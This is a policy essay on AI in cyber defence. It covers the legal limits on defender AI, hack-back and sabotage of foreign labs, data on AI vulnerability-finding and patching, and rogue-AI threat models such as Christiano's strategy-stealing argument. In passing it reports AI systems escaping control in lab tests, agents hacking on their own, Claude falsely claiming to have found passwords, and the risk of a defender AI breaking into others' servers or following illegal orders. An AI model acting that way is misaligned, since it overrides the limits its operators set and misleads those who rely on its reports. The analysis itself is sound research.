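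In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) a person, rather than the AI tool, does the "accessing". Techdirt, a technology blog, says the hard part is working out which person. The candidates include the user who set the goal, the company that runs the agent and the company that trained the model.

An operator of defender AI has the same problem. Suppose a hospital tells its AI to stop an attack, and the AI breaks into the server that the attack is coming from. The hospital didn't ask for a break-in, but it chose to run the AI, so a court might well hold it responsible. A careful hospital would restrict the AI to its own network. An operator can get into legal trouble even when its AI has the user's permission. *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*, from the International Center for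 Law & Economics, gives the example of Perplexity, whose AI shopped on Amazon for customers who had asked it to. A district judge found "strong evidence" that the company had violated federal and California hacking laws.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators", according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). The bill could close the gap for rogue AI. But if it made operators criminally liable for any unauthorized access by their agents, however careful the operators had been, defenders such as hospitals might choose not to run defender AI at all.

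Hendrycks and colleagues propose dealing with the agent's behavior more directly, through legal frameworks that hold AI agents to basic duties in the spirit of existing law. An agent would have to take reasonable care not to harm the public, avoid lying, and be loyal to the person it works for, as a lawyer is to a client. These duties can conflict. For example, shutting down a server that is attacking the agent's client might protect the client but harm other people who use that server.

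An AI can't pay damages or go to prison, so the duties would work only if developers trained agents to follow them and the law punished companies whose agents didn't. *Law-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, similarly argues that agents should be designed to obey the law, especially those working for governments. A police officer can refuse an illegal order, but an AI without this training might carry it out. This matters most for the national-lead and deterrence plans, which give government AI the most dangerous jobs.

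### Sharing threat data

A hospital that spots a new kind of attack can warn other hospitals, but its lawyers may worry that it will be sued over what it reveals. Competing companies also have to worry about antitrust law, because regular private exchanges between them can look like a cartel. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from both kinds of liability when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or with the federal government.

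That protection is close to running out. The law first expired in the fall of 2025, and Congress has since alternated between short renewals and lapses. It is next due to expire on December 11, 2026 (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the annual defense bill would renew the law for ten years, but the Senate version wouldn't. In November, thirty-five business groups asked for the longer renewal because AI can now find and exploit flaws at machine speed.

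The main obstacle to renewing the cyber information-sharing law is Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he will support a long renewal only if it includes an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. That amendment has little to do with warning organizations such as hospitals about hackers. The law has support in both parties, and the administration's top cyber officials want a simple extension.

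Sharing threat information would still be legal if the law lapsed. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange this information, told Roll Call that he hasn't seen much change so far, but he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting. This probably hurts small hospitals and waterworks more than security companies that were already sharing with each other. Daniel also blames lower federal staffing and funding for a drop in government alerts, so a permanent law wouldn't solve the whole problem.

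He would like Congress to renew the law for a few years and then update it for AI. The update could cover distillation attacks, which Amodei says explain how Chinese models came so close to the frontier. A law that lets American labs share information about suspicious customers is clearly useful for a national-lead strategy.

The law covers threats to computer systems but not DNA orders. A DNA company can report a customer to the FBI, but it has no equivalent protection when it warns a competitor, even though that warning could stop a terrorist from placing the order there instead. Congress could probably fix this fairly easily.

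### Cleaning other people's infected machines

Some owners of infected machines won't act even after a warning, and attackers can use those machines against everybody else. The FBI can sometimes clean them without the owners' permission, with a search warrant under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure.

Before December 2016, a judge could usually authorize searches only within his or her own district, one of 94 in the country. Under the amended rule, one judge can approve remote searches across the country if the investigation concerns damage to computers and the damaged machines are in at least five districts.

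The FBI used this power in 2021. Hackers had broken into email servers running Microsoft Exchange and installed web shells, small programs that let an outsider send commands to the server. Microsoft released fixes on March 2. Many owners cleaned up their servers, but hundreds of web shells remained in the United States. On April 9 a federal judge in Texas gave the FBI a warrant. The FBI copied each web shell as evidence, then sent a command through it that made the server delete only that file. It tried to notify the owners afterward.

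This worked, but the warrant came 38 days after the release of the fixes. The FBI also didn't repair the flaws or look for other malware, so owners who still didn't install the fixes could be hacked again.

In 2024 the FBI went a little further with home and office routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked. Besides deleting files, it made a reversible change to the firewall settings to keep the hackers out until the owners could secure the routers. Permanently installing new software would go further still, and it is doubtful that a rule about searching and seizing allows it.

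A defender AI would make that step much more tempting, because it could write a different repair for each old machine. But a warrant has to describe in advance what the government will search and seize, which is difficult when an AI will decide on the spot what each machine needs instead of deleting one known file. The five-district power also covers only machines that somebody has already damaged. If a waterworks is vulnerable but not infected, the FBI can do little more than warn it.

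"AI as Normal Technology" probably needs these cleanups more than the other plans do, because it leaves so much to understaffed institutions. Buterin might object to letting a central agency enter people's computers, even to help.

Software companies may be better placed than the FBI to repair machines. Customers who accept automatic updates have already consented, so a company can lawfully repair millions of machines overnight. AI could help it do this faster without any change in the law. Automatic updates don't reach machines whose owners turned them off, or equipment from companies that no longer exist. A volunteer who released a worm to patch those machines would violate the CFAA despite intending to help.

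### Disabling an attacker's machines

Companies sometimes want to retaliate against attackers. Lawfare describes the traditional "hack back" as a victim breaking into the attacker's systems, though people now also use the term for milder measures, such as changing one's own network to waste an intruder's time. A hospital can generally set up decoy patient records on its own servers, but it can't break into a thief's computer to delete stolen records, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) protects that computer too and has no exception for victims.

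There is good reason to restrict striking back, because attackers usually work through hijacked computers, which may belong to someone uninvolved, such as a dentist. A defender AI that struck back within seconds would have very little time to check whose computer it was attacking. If it identified the right machine 95 percent of the time and hospitals used it 10,000 times a year, it would attack the wrong machine 500 times a year.

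Congress has considered loosening the ban several times. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Representative Tom Graves introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have let victims who first notified the FBI enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt the attack. It would not have let them destroy other people's data, and it never passed. In 2025 Representative David Schweikert proposed reviving letters of marque for use against cybercriminals. These licenses once let private ships attack a country's enemies. Even if Congress allowed private counterattacks, they could still be crimes in the country where the target machine is.

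The Trump administration's cyber strategy, published in March 2026, is friendlier to private action and calls for incentives for companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. But a strategy can't suspend a criminal law, so a company that relied on it to hack back could still be prosecuted. Companies would have firmer legal footing if they worked for the government. Isenberg (2026) reports in *Senate FY27 NDAA Opens Door to Contractor Cyber Operations* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill includes a pilot program that would let contractors carry out cyber access operations under US Cyber Command. The military would choose the targets and take responsibility for mistakes.

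Companies can also go to court. Since 2010 Microsoft has repeatedly sued the unknown people who run networks of infected computers and won court orders to take over the web addresses they use to send commands. This is slower than a counterattack, but a judge looks at the evidence first, and AI could help gather that evidence more quickly. When an attack comes from a rented server, the simplest lawful response is often to call the company that owns the server, which can switch it off under its contract with the renter.

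The government has much broader powers. The CFAA exempts the lawful activities of police and intelligence agencies. In 2018 Congress confirmed that the military may conduct secret cyber operations, even outside a war, without the approval process for covert action. It also authorized the military to disrupt active campaigns of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. The national-lead and deterrence plans rely on this kind of power, and the government doesn't need a new US law to use it against a foreign hacker. Inside the US, the military's role is much more limited, so the FBI would normally have to handle a hijacked machine in Ohio.

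### Restricting a model

A developer can withhold its own model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In 2026, people began to debate whether the US government can force a developer to do so.

Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, directs the attorney general to make crimes committed with AI a priority. Forkast's *Who is the defendant when an AI agent acts autonomously* criticizes it for assuming that a human is always wielding the AI. The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release, and says it is not intended to require licenses. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis on the Lawfare website, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced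 models, which came back on July 1, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The analysis treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

Export controls appeal to an administration that wants to act quickly, because Congress exempted most decisions under them from the usual court review. This also makes them easy to abuse. Kapoor and Narayanan called export controls on chips a modest intervention, but using them to pull a domestic company's product within days is much closer to their idea of an extraordinary one. Pulling the product also took the models away from any defenders using them.

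This legal power is also much weaker against models that attackers can download. No American official can order Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro, let alone recall the copies. A ban on publishing weights in the United States would probably face a free-speech challenge. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the government once treated encryption software as a dangerous export and criminally investigated a programmer for releasing some. Court rulings and policy changes eventually rolled back the restrictions. Courts might treat model weights differently from source code, because weights are much less like human writing.

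The European Union has clearer powers. Since August 2, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

These powers have gaps. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research keeps the Commission from policing tests inside a lab, where several AI systems have escaped control, The Next Web reported in October. The AI Act also doesn't cover AI used only for military or national security purposes. Buterin predicted this kind of gap. He thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and that safety rules exempt a government's own military by default, a criticism he also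 makes of liability.

His hardware pause is partly meant to get around this problem, because it would stop the army's industrial AI chips along with everyone else's. He prefers it to export controls, which he thinks reflect trust in only one's own side.

But the law would first have to require chipmakers to install the component that checks for the weekly signatures, and the United States and China would both have to buy chips for their own armed forces that international bodies could turn off. The United States could perhaps require the component in chips it lets companies export, but that would not cover chips used in the United States, and China could use chips it makes itself. The three bodies that would sign each week would also need legal authority that no international organization has now. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can inspect a reactor but cannot shut it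 down. So the pause needs a treaty, laws in the main chip-producing countries and several years of manufacturing before anyone could use it. Neither government is likely to agree to this unless it is already badly frightened.

### Sabotaging a foreign project

The deterrence plan depends on attacking foreign datacenters, which US law would often allow but international law mostly would not. A president can order a covert operation against a datacenter after formally finding that it is necessary and informing Congress's intelligence committees, or can use the military's cyber powers. An open missile strike would raise the old dispute over when a president needs Congress's approval to fight.

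Whether a step on the escalation ladder is legal under international law depends on what it does. Spying on a rival country's lab breaks that country's laws, but no general treaty bans it. Secretly corrupting a training run is harder to justify, because countries may not coerce each other over matters that each is free to decide for itself. Without a treaty on AI, training a model is one of those matters. Governments disagree about whether a hack that causes no physical damage violates a country's sovereignty. France has said it can, while Britain doesn't accept that sovereignty creates a separate rule against such hacks.

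Physical destruction is the clearest case. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the use of force against another state, and most governments accept that this includes a cyberattack with effects like those of a bomb. A missile strike on a datacenter would certainly count, and malicious code that burned the building down very probably would too.

The same article forbids threats of force. The International Court of Justice reasoned in 1996 that if using force in a given situation would be illegal, threatening to use it is illegal too. MAIM asks states to say clearly in advance what they would do, but warning China that an intelligence recursion will bring missile strikes could violate the Charter even if nobody ever fires a missile.

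The UN Charter has two exceptions to its ban on force. The Security Council can authorize force, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto that. A state can also defend itself under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments, including the American one, think this covers an attack that is about to happen. The classic test requires a need for self-defense that leaves no time to deliberate, and a training run that might produce a dominant AI next year is far from meeting that test.

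Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 is probably the nearest precedent. Israel argued that it had to act before the reactor could help Iraq make nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

A state can do somewhat more through countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that become lawful as a response to another state's illegal act. They have to be proportionate, aim to make the other state stop, and be reversible as far as possible, and they can't involve force. If China were hacking American labs, the United States could perhaps disrupt the computers doing the hacking. It couldn't use the hacking to justify wrecking an unrelated Chinese training run, and it couldn't take countermeasures against a Chinese lab merely for getting ahead, because getting ahead isn't illegal.

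A treaty could make some sabotage lawful. If both countries had signed an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose, a secret intelligence recursion would violate it, and the other side could lawfully respond with a limited cyberattack. Bombing would still be illegal without Security Council authorization or a real case of self-defense. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats of sabotage will come first and a verifiable agreement later, but the agreement would have to come first to make the sabotage lawful.

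A state might also plead necessity, which can excuse an otherwise illegal act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. Necessity seems to be the best legal argument for stopping an AI project that is visibly slipping out of its developers' control. The argument is much weaker against a project that is under control and winning. Lawyers also disagree about whether necessity can ever excuse the use of force.

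Defenders of MAIM can fairly reply that great powers break these rules when they think their survival is at stake. The law would still affect whether allies shared intelligence or let aircraft use their bases, and how the target saw the first mild attack. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. Under MAIM, it would have to treat a Chinese hack of an American AI lab as a warning within an understood system of deterrence, even though its prosecutors would have good reason to treat it as a crime.

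## How well has AI defended software so far?

All four plans assume that AI can help defenders keep up with attackers. Software is the best place to check this, because people can count the flaws, the fixes and the break-ins. As of late 2026, AI finds flaws far faster than people did and often writes a decent fix, but the remaining steps depend on people who are short of time and on equipment that is hard to update.

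### One flaw, from discovery to installation

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, gives the example of a flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found that spring in WolfSSL, an encryption library that runs in billions of devices. WolfSSL checks certificates, the signed files that prove who a website belongs to. The flaw would have let an attacker forge a certificate and run a fake bank website that looked genuine. Five things have to happen before a flaw like this stops being dangerous.

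AI now does most of the *discovery* of mistakes in software. A model can read through the code of a thousand libraries at once, looking for them.

*Confirmation* means showing that the flaw is real, since a report may describe code that no attacker can reach. Mythos Preview helped by building a working attack. In Anthropic's usual process, people at an outside security firm then reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists, and write to the code's maintainers.

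*Repair* is the maintainers' job. AI can draft the change and run the tests, but a maintainer has to decide whether to accept it, and will have to support it for years if they do.

*Release* means publishing a new version, usually with an entry in the CVE catalog, the public list of known flaws. This flaw is CVE-2026-5194, and its fix had been released by the time of Anthropic's May report.

*Installation* is the longest step for a library like wolfSSL, because the library is built into other companies' products. A router maker has to add the new version to its own software, test it and send it out, and then the owner has to install it. AI can help the router maker with testing, but it can't do much about owners who don't think to update their routers.

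### Contests and company programs

The cleanest measurements of the early steps come from the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' AI systems worked without human help on real open-source programs in which the organizers had planted flaws. Systems earned points for finding a flaw, proving it with an input that triggered it, and repairing it without breaking the program. Together, they found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair, and a task cost about $152. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and wrote repairs for 11.

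In 2025, AI could already find a software flaw and produce a plausible repair for less than a day of a programmer's work costs. But the contest didn't require anyone to persuade maintainers to accept a stranger's code, or to get users such as hospitals to install it.

Google has used AI for the same steps on software in everyday use. In July 2025 it announced that its Big Sleep agent had found a flaw in SQLite, a very common database program, that attackers knew about and were about to use. The developers fixed it first. Another Google system, CodeMender, writes repairs, and in its first six months it contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some of them to programs with millions of lines of code. That isn't many, probably in part because people reviewed every fix.

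In 2025, OpenAI's Aardvark agent found 92 percent of the known and planted flaws in a set of test programs. OpenAI released a successor, Codex Security, in March 2026, and reported that the tool had scanned 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and flagged 792 critical flaws and 10,561 high-severity ones. The number of flaws actually fixed could be very different. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program gives verified defenders models with fewer restrictions on hacking work.

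The models have improved quickly since DARPA's contest. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites CyberGym, an academic test on which language models found under 20 percent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026.

### What happened to Project Glasswing's findings

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. Its partners were about 50 trusted defenders, mostly large organizations checking their own software. Within about a month, they had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148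 with an older Claude model.

The partners also used Mythos Preview for other defensive jobs. At one bank, it helped staff stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls.

These organizations own the code they are checking, so whoever learns about a flaw can order the repair. The companies that use Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanning tool, can do the same. In the tool's first three weeks, those companies patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy.

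Defending open-source software has gone much more slowly. Much of the internet depends on this software, but volunteers maintain a lot of it, and Anthropic has to report flaws to them and wait. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) tracks what has happened to the flaws its models have found in open-source projects.

| Stage | Findings by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
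| An outside security firm checked it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

The reported flaws are not a subset of the checked ones, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without the outside check. Maintainers had released fixes for only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and for fewer than one in fifty of the possible flaws.

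In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. At that point maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said that flaws of this kind took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only flaws already patched, it is too low, because it leaves out the ones that are taking longer.

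VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports even fewer fixes: 217 in total, with only 15 new ones between early September and early November, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the counts differ because the 217 are findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report.

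The larger number seems the better guide to how many flaws are gone. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) puts it at 421 in early September, so maintainers fixed about 208 more in two months, not 15. That is still slow, because at that rate they would need more than three years to deal with the 4,458 reports open in November, even if Anthropic sent no more. The estimate is rough, since many of those reports were only a few weeks old and some describe flaws that aren't real or don't need fixing.

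VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, and Anthropic sells the model that finds them, so neither is disinterested. But Anthropic also says that human checking is the bottleneck, and that some maintainers have asked it to slow down.

### Are the reports any good?

The outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they checked, but they checked only a sixth of all the findings. A flaw counts as confirmed even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainers don't think it is worth fixing.

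Claude is worse at judging how serious a flaw is. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3 percent high or critical. Volunteers with limited time therefore still have to work out which of the reports marked "critical" matter.

Checking the flaws that AI reports takes time for the developers of software such as curl, which billions of devices use to transfer data. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours on five flaws that Mythos had supposedly confirmed. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real security flaw of low severity. VulnCheck reports that curl later published its verdicts on a batch of 34 reports from Anthropic. It had rejected 19, accepted six as low-severity, and had yet to assess nine. Since October 26, curl has made people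 file less serious reports in public because it was getting an "avalanche" of them from all sources.

Curl is probably unusually hard to find flaws in, because people have been attacking and testing it for decades. A sloppier program would have more real flaws to find and would tend to have fewer people able to fix them.

Careful checking seems to help. Cornelißen runs a small project that uses AI to search open-source software for flaws, and its staff check every finding and attach evidence before a maintainer sees it. The staff had reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers had fixed 80 percent of them. The sample is tiny, and Cornelißen has an interest in the comparison, but the result suggests that maintainers will act on reports they can trust. The security firm Trail of Bits, which came second in DARPA's contest, also lists a proposed code change beside the flaws it has found.

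Most recently, Anthropic has let maintainers skip the wait for human review by signing up for its *OSS Scanner* (2026), which sends them reports straight from the model. Anthropic says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and that many can't, so the healthiest projects benefit most.

Delay also gives other people time to find the same flaws. VulnCheck counted two duplicates among Anthropic's findings in September and more than 1,600 in November, and at least some of these are flaws that someone else found while Anthropic's report was waiting. VulnCheck treats the duplicates as a sign of waste, but I think they are more worrying, because if two defenders can independently find the same flaw, an attacker probably can too.

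### Proving that a program can't crash

A way out of this endless finding and fixing is to prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. This is formal verification. It has three parts:

1. a specification, which states in mathematical language what the program must or must never do;
2. a model of the program and the machine that runs it;
3. a proof that the program in the model always meets the specification.

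Suppose a program copies a name from a file into a space that holds 32 letters. A longer name will overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which is a classic way for attackers to take over a machine. A fuzzer tests only some of the possible files, but a proof can show that the program always checks the name's length before copying, whatever the file contains.

Proofs like this are very long. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. AI suits the task well because a simple program called a proof checker can verify each step. The checker rejects any proof with a mistake, so people don't have to trust the model or read thousands of pages of its reasoning.

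Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Claude to formally verify open-source libraries. Claude took the test programs that Google's fuzzing service already runs on these libraries and turned them into proofs for 123 libraries. When it found a bug that made a proof impossible, it patched the bug first. Some of these bugs had gone unnoticed for years.

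EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 starting points in the libraries, about two per library. They show that for any input smaller than 64 megabytes, the compiled program will finish normally without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks.

That is a remarkable result given how long seL4 took, but it leaves a lot uncovered. The proofs don't apply to parts of a library that the test programs never reach, or to programs that run parallel threads. They also assume a simplified Linux system on a RISC-V chip, while most servers and desktop computers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) announced a proof that covers a whole program running on x86, so proofs for x86 may catch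 up fairly soon.

Writing the specification is harder. The worst flaw in wolfSSL let a device accept a forged certificate, which can happen without a crash, so a proof that wolfSSL never crashes would not have ruled it out. That would require specifying exactly when a certificate is valid. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, writing specifications and models has become the bottleneck. They work for a verification company, but their point is hard to dispute.

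Users can also misunderstand what a company has verified. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* described five new vulnerabilities in encryption libraries from Cryspen, a company known for formal verification. Cryspen's reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), stressed the need to be precise about which code the proofs cover, against what specification, and what they assume. A hospital's purchasing department is unlikely to read such a document closely.

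*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* sensibly recommends starting with small, widely used programs (under 200,000 lines of code) and planning from the start how people will adopt the verified version. Planning for adoption matters because the proof doesn't protect anyone still running the old version.

### Is Buterin right about mature software?

Buterin expects software security to strongly favor defenders eventually, after many bugs have been found. The formal proofs are the best evidence for his view so far. No attacker, however intelligent, can crash a program that has been proven not to crash, as long as the proof's model matches the real machine. Firefox also fits his prediction, because Mozilla ran a powerful bug-finder on the browser and fixed the bugs it found.

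A real test would be to scan the same program with the same model every few months and see whether the number of new flaws falls toward zero. Anthropic's total rose from about 26,000 in early September to about 38,000 in early November, but it can't show this because Anthropic was adding new projects and using new models.

Buterin's prediction may hold for Firefox, but most exposed software isn't like Firefox. Much of the software in hospitals and town halls falls under the exceptions he allows for, such as software whose makers don't care much about security. His prediction is also about the code itself, while attackers break into the copies people have installed.

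### How quickly do people install fixes?

Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* measured how quickly owners deal with flaws that the US government knows attackers are using, which are the ones owners have most reason to fix. Owners had still not dealt with 47 percent of these flaws 60 days after a fix came out, 20 percent after 180 days, and 8 percent after a year.

The first number is close to the pace in the earlier worked example, where operators fix half of the remaining systems every two months. If that pace held, only 1.6 percent would be left unfixed after a year. The real figure is five times as high because operators do the easy updates first.

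Firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network are especially exposed because attackers can reach them directly. Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report found that organizations completely fixed only 54 percent of the flaws it tracked in these devices over the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

Attackers now exploit flaws sooner after a fix is released. Google's security firm Mandiant calculated that, for flaws that attackers exploited, the average time from fix to attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Most of that fall came before language models could have contributed much. Since then, an open-weight model has turned published browser fixes into working attacks in under two days, as Ament and colleagues showed.

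This strains the customs that defenders follow. Someone who finds a flaw normally keeps quiet for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix appears, so that users have time to update. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents undermine these embargoes because they can work out an attack from public clues. In an open-source project, the fix itself is often a clue, because anyone can see the changed code before the new version is ready. An attacker who can work out an attack in two days can use it long before a 45-day embargo ends.

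A flaw in a shared component is harder to patch everywhere. Zorz (2026) reports in *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* that attackers were exploiting a bug in Brotli, a compression library, in October 2026. Fixed versions of Node.js, which runs many websites, were available. But other software also contains Brotli, and an administrator who updated Node.js might not have known that the same bug was in something else.

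Fixes take longest to reach old equipment. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry worm used two months later, but the worm still disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. In 2024 the inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency had 1,062 drinking water systems scanned from the outside, and 97 of them, serving about 27 million people, had critical or high-risk weaknesses. These figures predate Mythos, so they show how far behind these institutions were when the first defender's window opened, but not whether AI has helped since.

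AI could in principle write a patch for a 20-year-old pump controller, but someone would still have to test it on a real pump. Many old controllers have no safe way to receive new software, so they have to be isolated or replaced, as Anthropic's framework proposes.

### What have attackers done with AI?

In February 2026, Amazon's security team reported that a Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The AI helped with planning and wrote tools that would previously have required a larger and more skilled team.

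The firewalls had control pages open to the internet and weak passwords with no second login check, so the criminal didn't need any previously unknown flaws to get in. When a network had up-to-date software and decent protection, the attack usually failed and the criminal moved on to an easier victim.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary defenses still work against attackers who use AI. It also shows the limits of bug-finding, because the criminal would still have got in even if Project Glasswing had fixed every flaw in those firewalls' software. Anthropic's advice to network defenders includes the routine measures that would have helped, such as safer default settings and a second login check.

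More capable attackers use AI too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in attacks on about 30 organizations. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that turned out not to work. Better models presumably make this mistake less often.

A more reassuring figure comes from VulnCheck, which credits 442 CVE entries to Anthropic by November 2026 and knows of only two that attackers have used. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger from AI-discovered flaws isn't amounting to much. But the count would also be low if defenders were fixing dangerous flaws before anyone attacked them. The figure is also reassuring only about published flaws, which have already gone through most of the process, and the flaws most likely to cause trouble may be among the thousands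 still unpublished.

All this evidence probably undercounts attackers' use of AI. Anthropic can study a criminal who uses Claude because the requests pass through its servers. Nobody receives a record when a criminal runs an open-weight model at home, and a victim usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code. (The break-ins that AI agents carried out on their own during tests are a separate problem.)

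### Who would pay for the slow steps?

Finding a flaw, demonstrating it and drafting a repair are now fast, but checking the repair, getting a maintainer to accept it and installing it are still slow. Companies could speed up some of these slow steps by letting AI apply repairs without asking, but so far they have been cautious. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Security now scans code with the newer Mythos 5, and that a human must approve each fix before deployment. This is reasonable while a bad fix can take down a hospital's records, but it means fixes still have to wait for a person.

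Most of the new money has gone to the fast steps. In August Anthropic set up a Defender Advantage Fund with $35 million in Claude credits, on top of $4 million in earlier donations. The fund aims to patch flaws in widely used projects, automate scans and patches, and find designs that rule out whole classes of attack (TNW, 2026). *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes how other companies are pooling their efforts.

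Maintainers can use the credits only for computing time, not as income. If each of the 4,458 open reports took a skilled programmer two days at $1,000 a day, handling them all would cost about $9 million, which is a quarter of the value of the credits but more than twice the donations. The companies that depend on this software could easily afford that, so the main difficulty is getting the money to the few people who know the code well enough and finding more of them.

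Installation costs far more, because it happens in so many places. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If each needed $20,000 a year to pay someone to keep its computers updated and its controllers off the internet, the total would be $1 billion a year, before replacing any old equipment. Hospitals, schools and town halls would need their own budgets. Cities already pay for neglected systems when they are attacked. Baltimore refused to pay a ransom of about $76,000 in 2019, and city officials put the cost of the attack at around $18 million.

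No AI company has offered to pay for this, and a small town can't easily raise the money, so most of it would have to come from governments or equipment manufacturers. The European Union has made manufacturers responsible for new products. Since September 11, 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required them to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and from December 2027 it will generally require them to supply security updates for at least five years after a sale. That should make the next generation of pump controllers easier to defend, but the waterworks will be mostly responsible for the controllers already installed.

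## What if the attacker or the defender is an AI acting on its own?

When AI defends software today, a person usually tells it which code to check and approves the fix. The plans expect it to do much more later, such as guarding networks around the clock and monitoring other AI systems. A defender AI can do these jobs only if it does what its operator wants. If it doesn't, a hospital or power company that uses it has given an intruder access to its systems.

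All four plans assume an obedient defender. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for this assumption most directly, since they would treat any AI as possibly misaligned and limit what it can access. Buterin wants local models from many suppliers, but his reply to *AI 2027* still needs a second-strongest AI that is loyal to somebody. Aschenbrenner hopes a national lead will give researchers time to solve misalignment. Hendrycks and colleagues would use AI to monitor automated AI research, which leaves open whether the monitor is loyal.

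### Could trustworthy AIs copy a rogue AI's strategy?

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a general argument for optimism. Suppose a rogue AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources, and people with trustworthy AIs control the other 99 percent. These people can be treated as 99 groups, each with as many resources as the rogue AI. If every group can copy whatever the rogue AI does to gain influence, each should do about as well as it does, so people should end up with about 99 percent of the influence.

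The strategy-stealing assumption is that, for any strategy a rogue AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has one that works about as well. The influence those people gain also has to be flexible, so that they can decide later what to do with it.

If the assumption holds, defenders need to start with most of the resources and have AI that does what they want and is about as capable as the rogue AI, but they don't need to predict which weapon the rogue will invent.

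Christiano lists many ways the assumption could fail, and thinks the most important is that alignment may be too hard. If people can build very smart AIs but can't make them loyal, building a smarter AI is a good strategy for the rogue but a terrible one for everybody else. This is a more general form of Kokotajlo's objection to Buterin.

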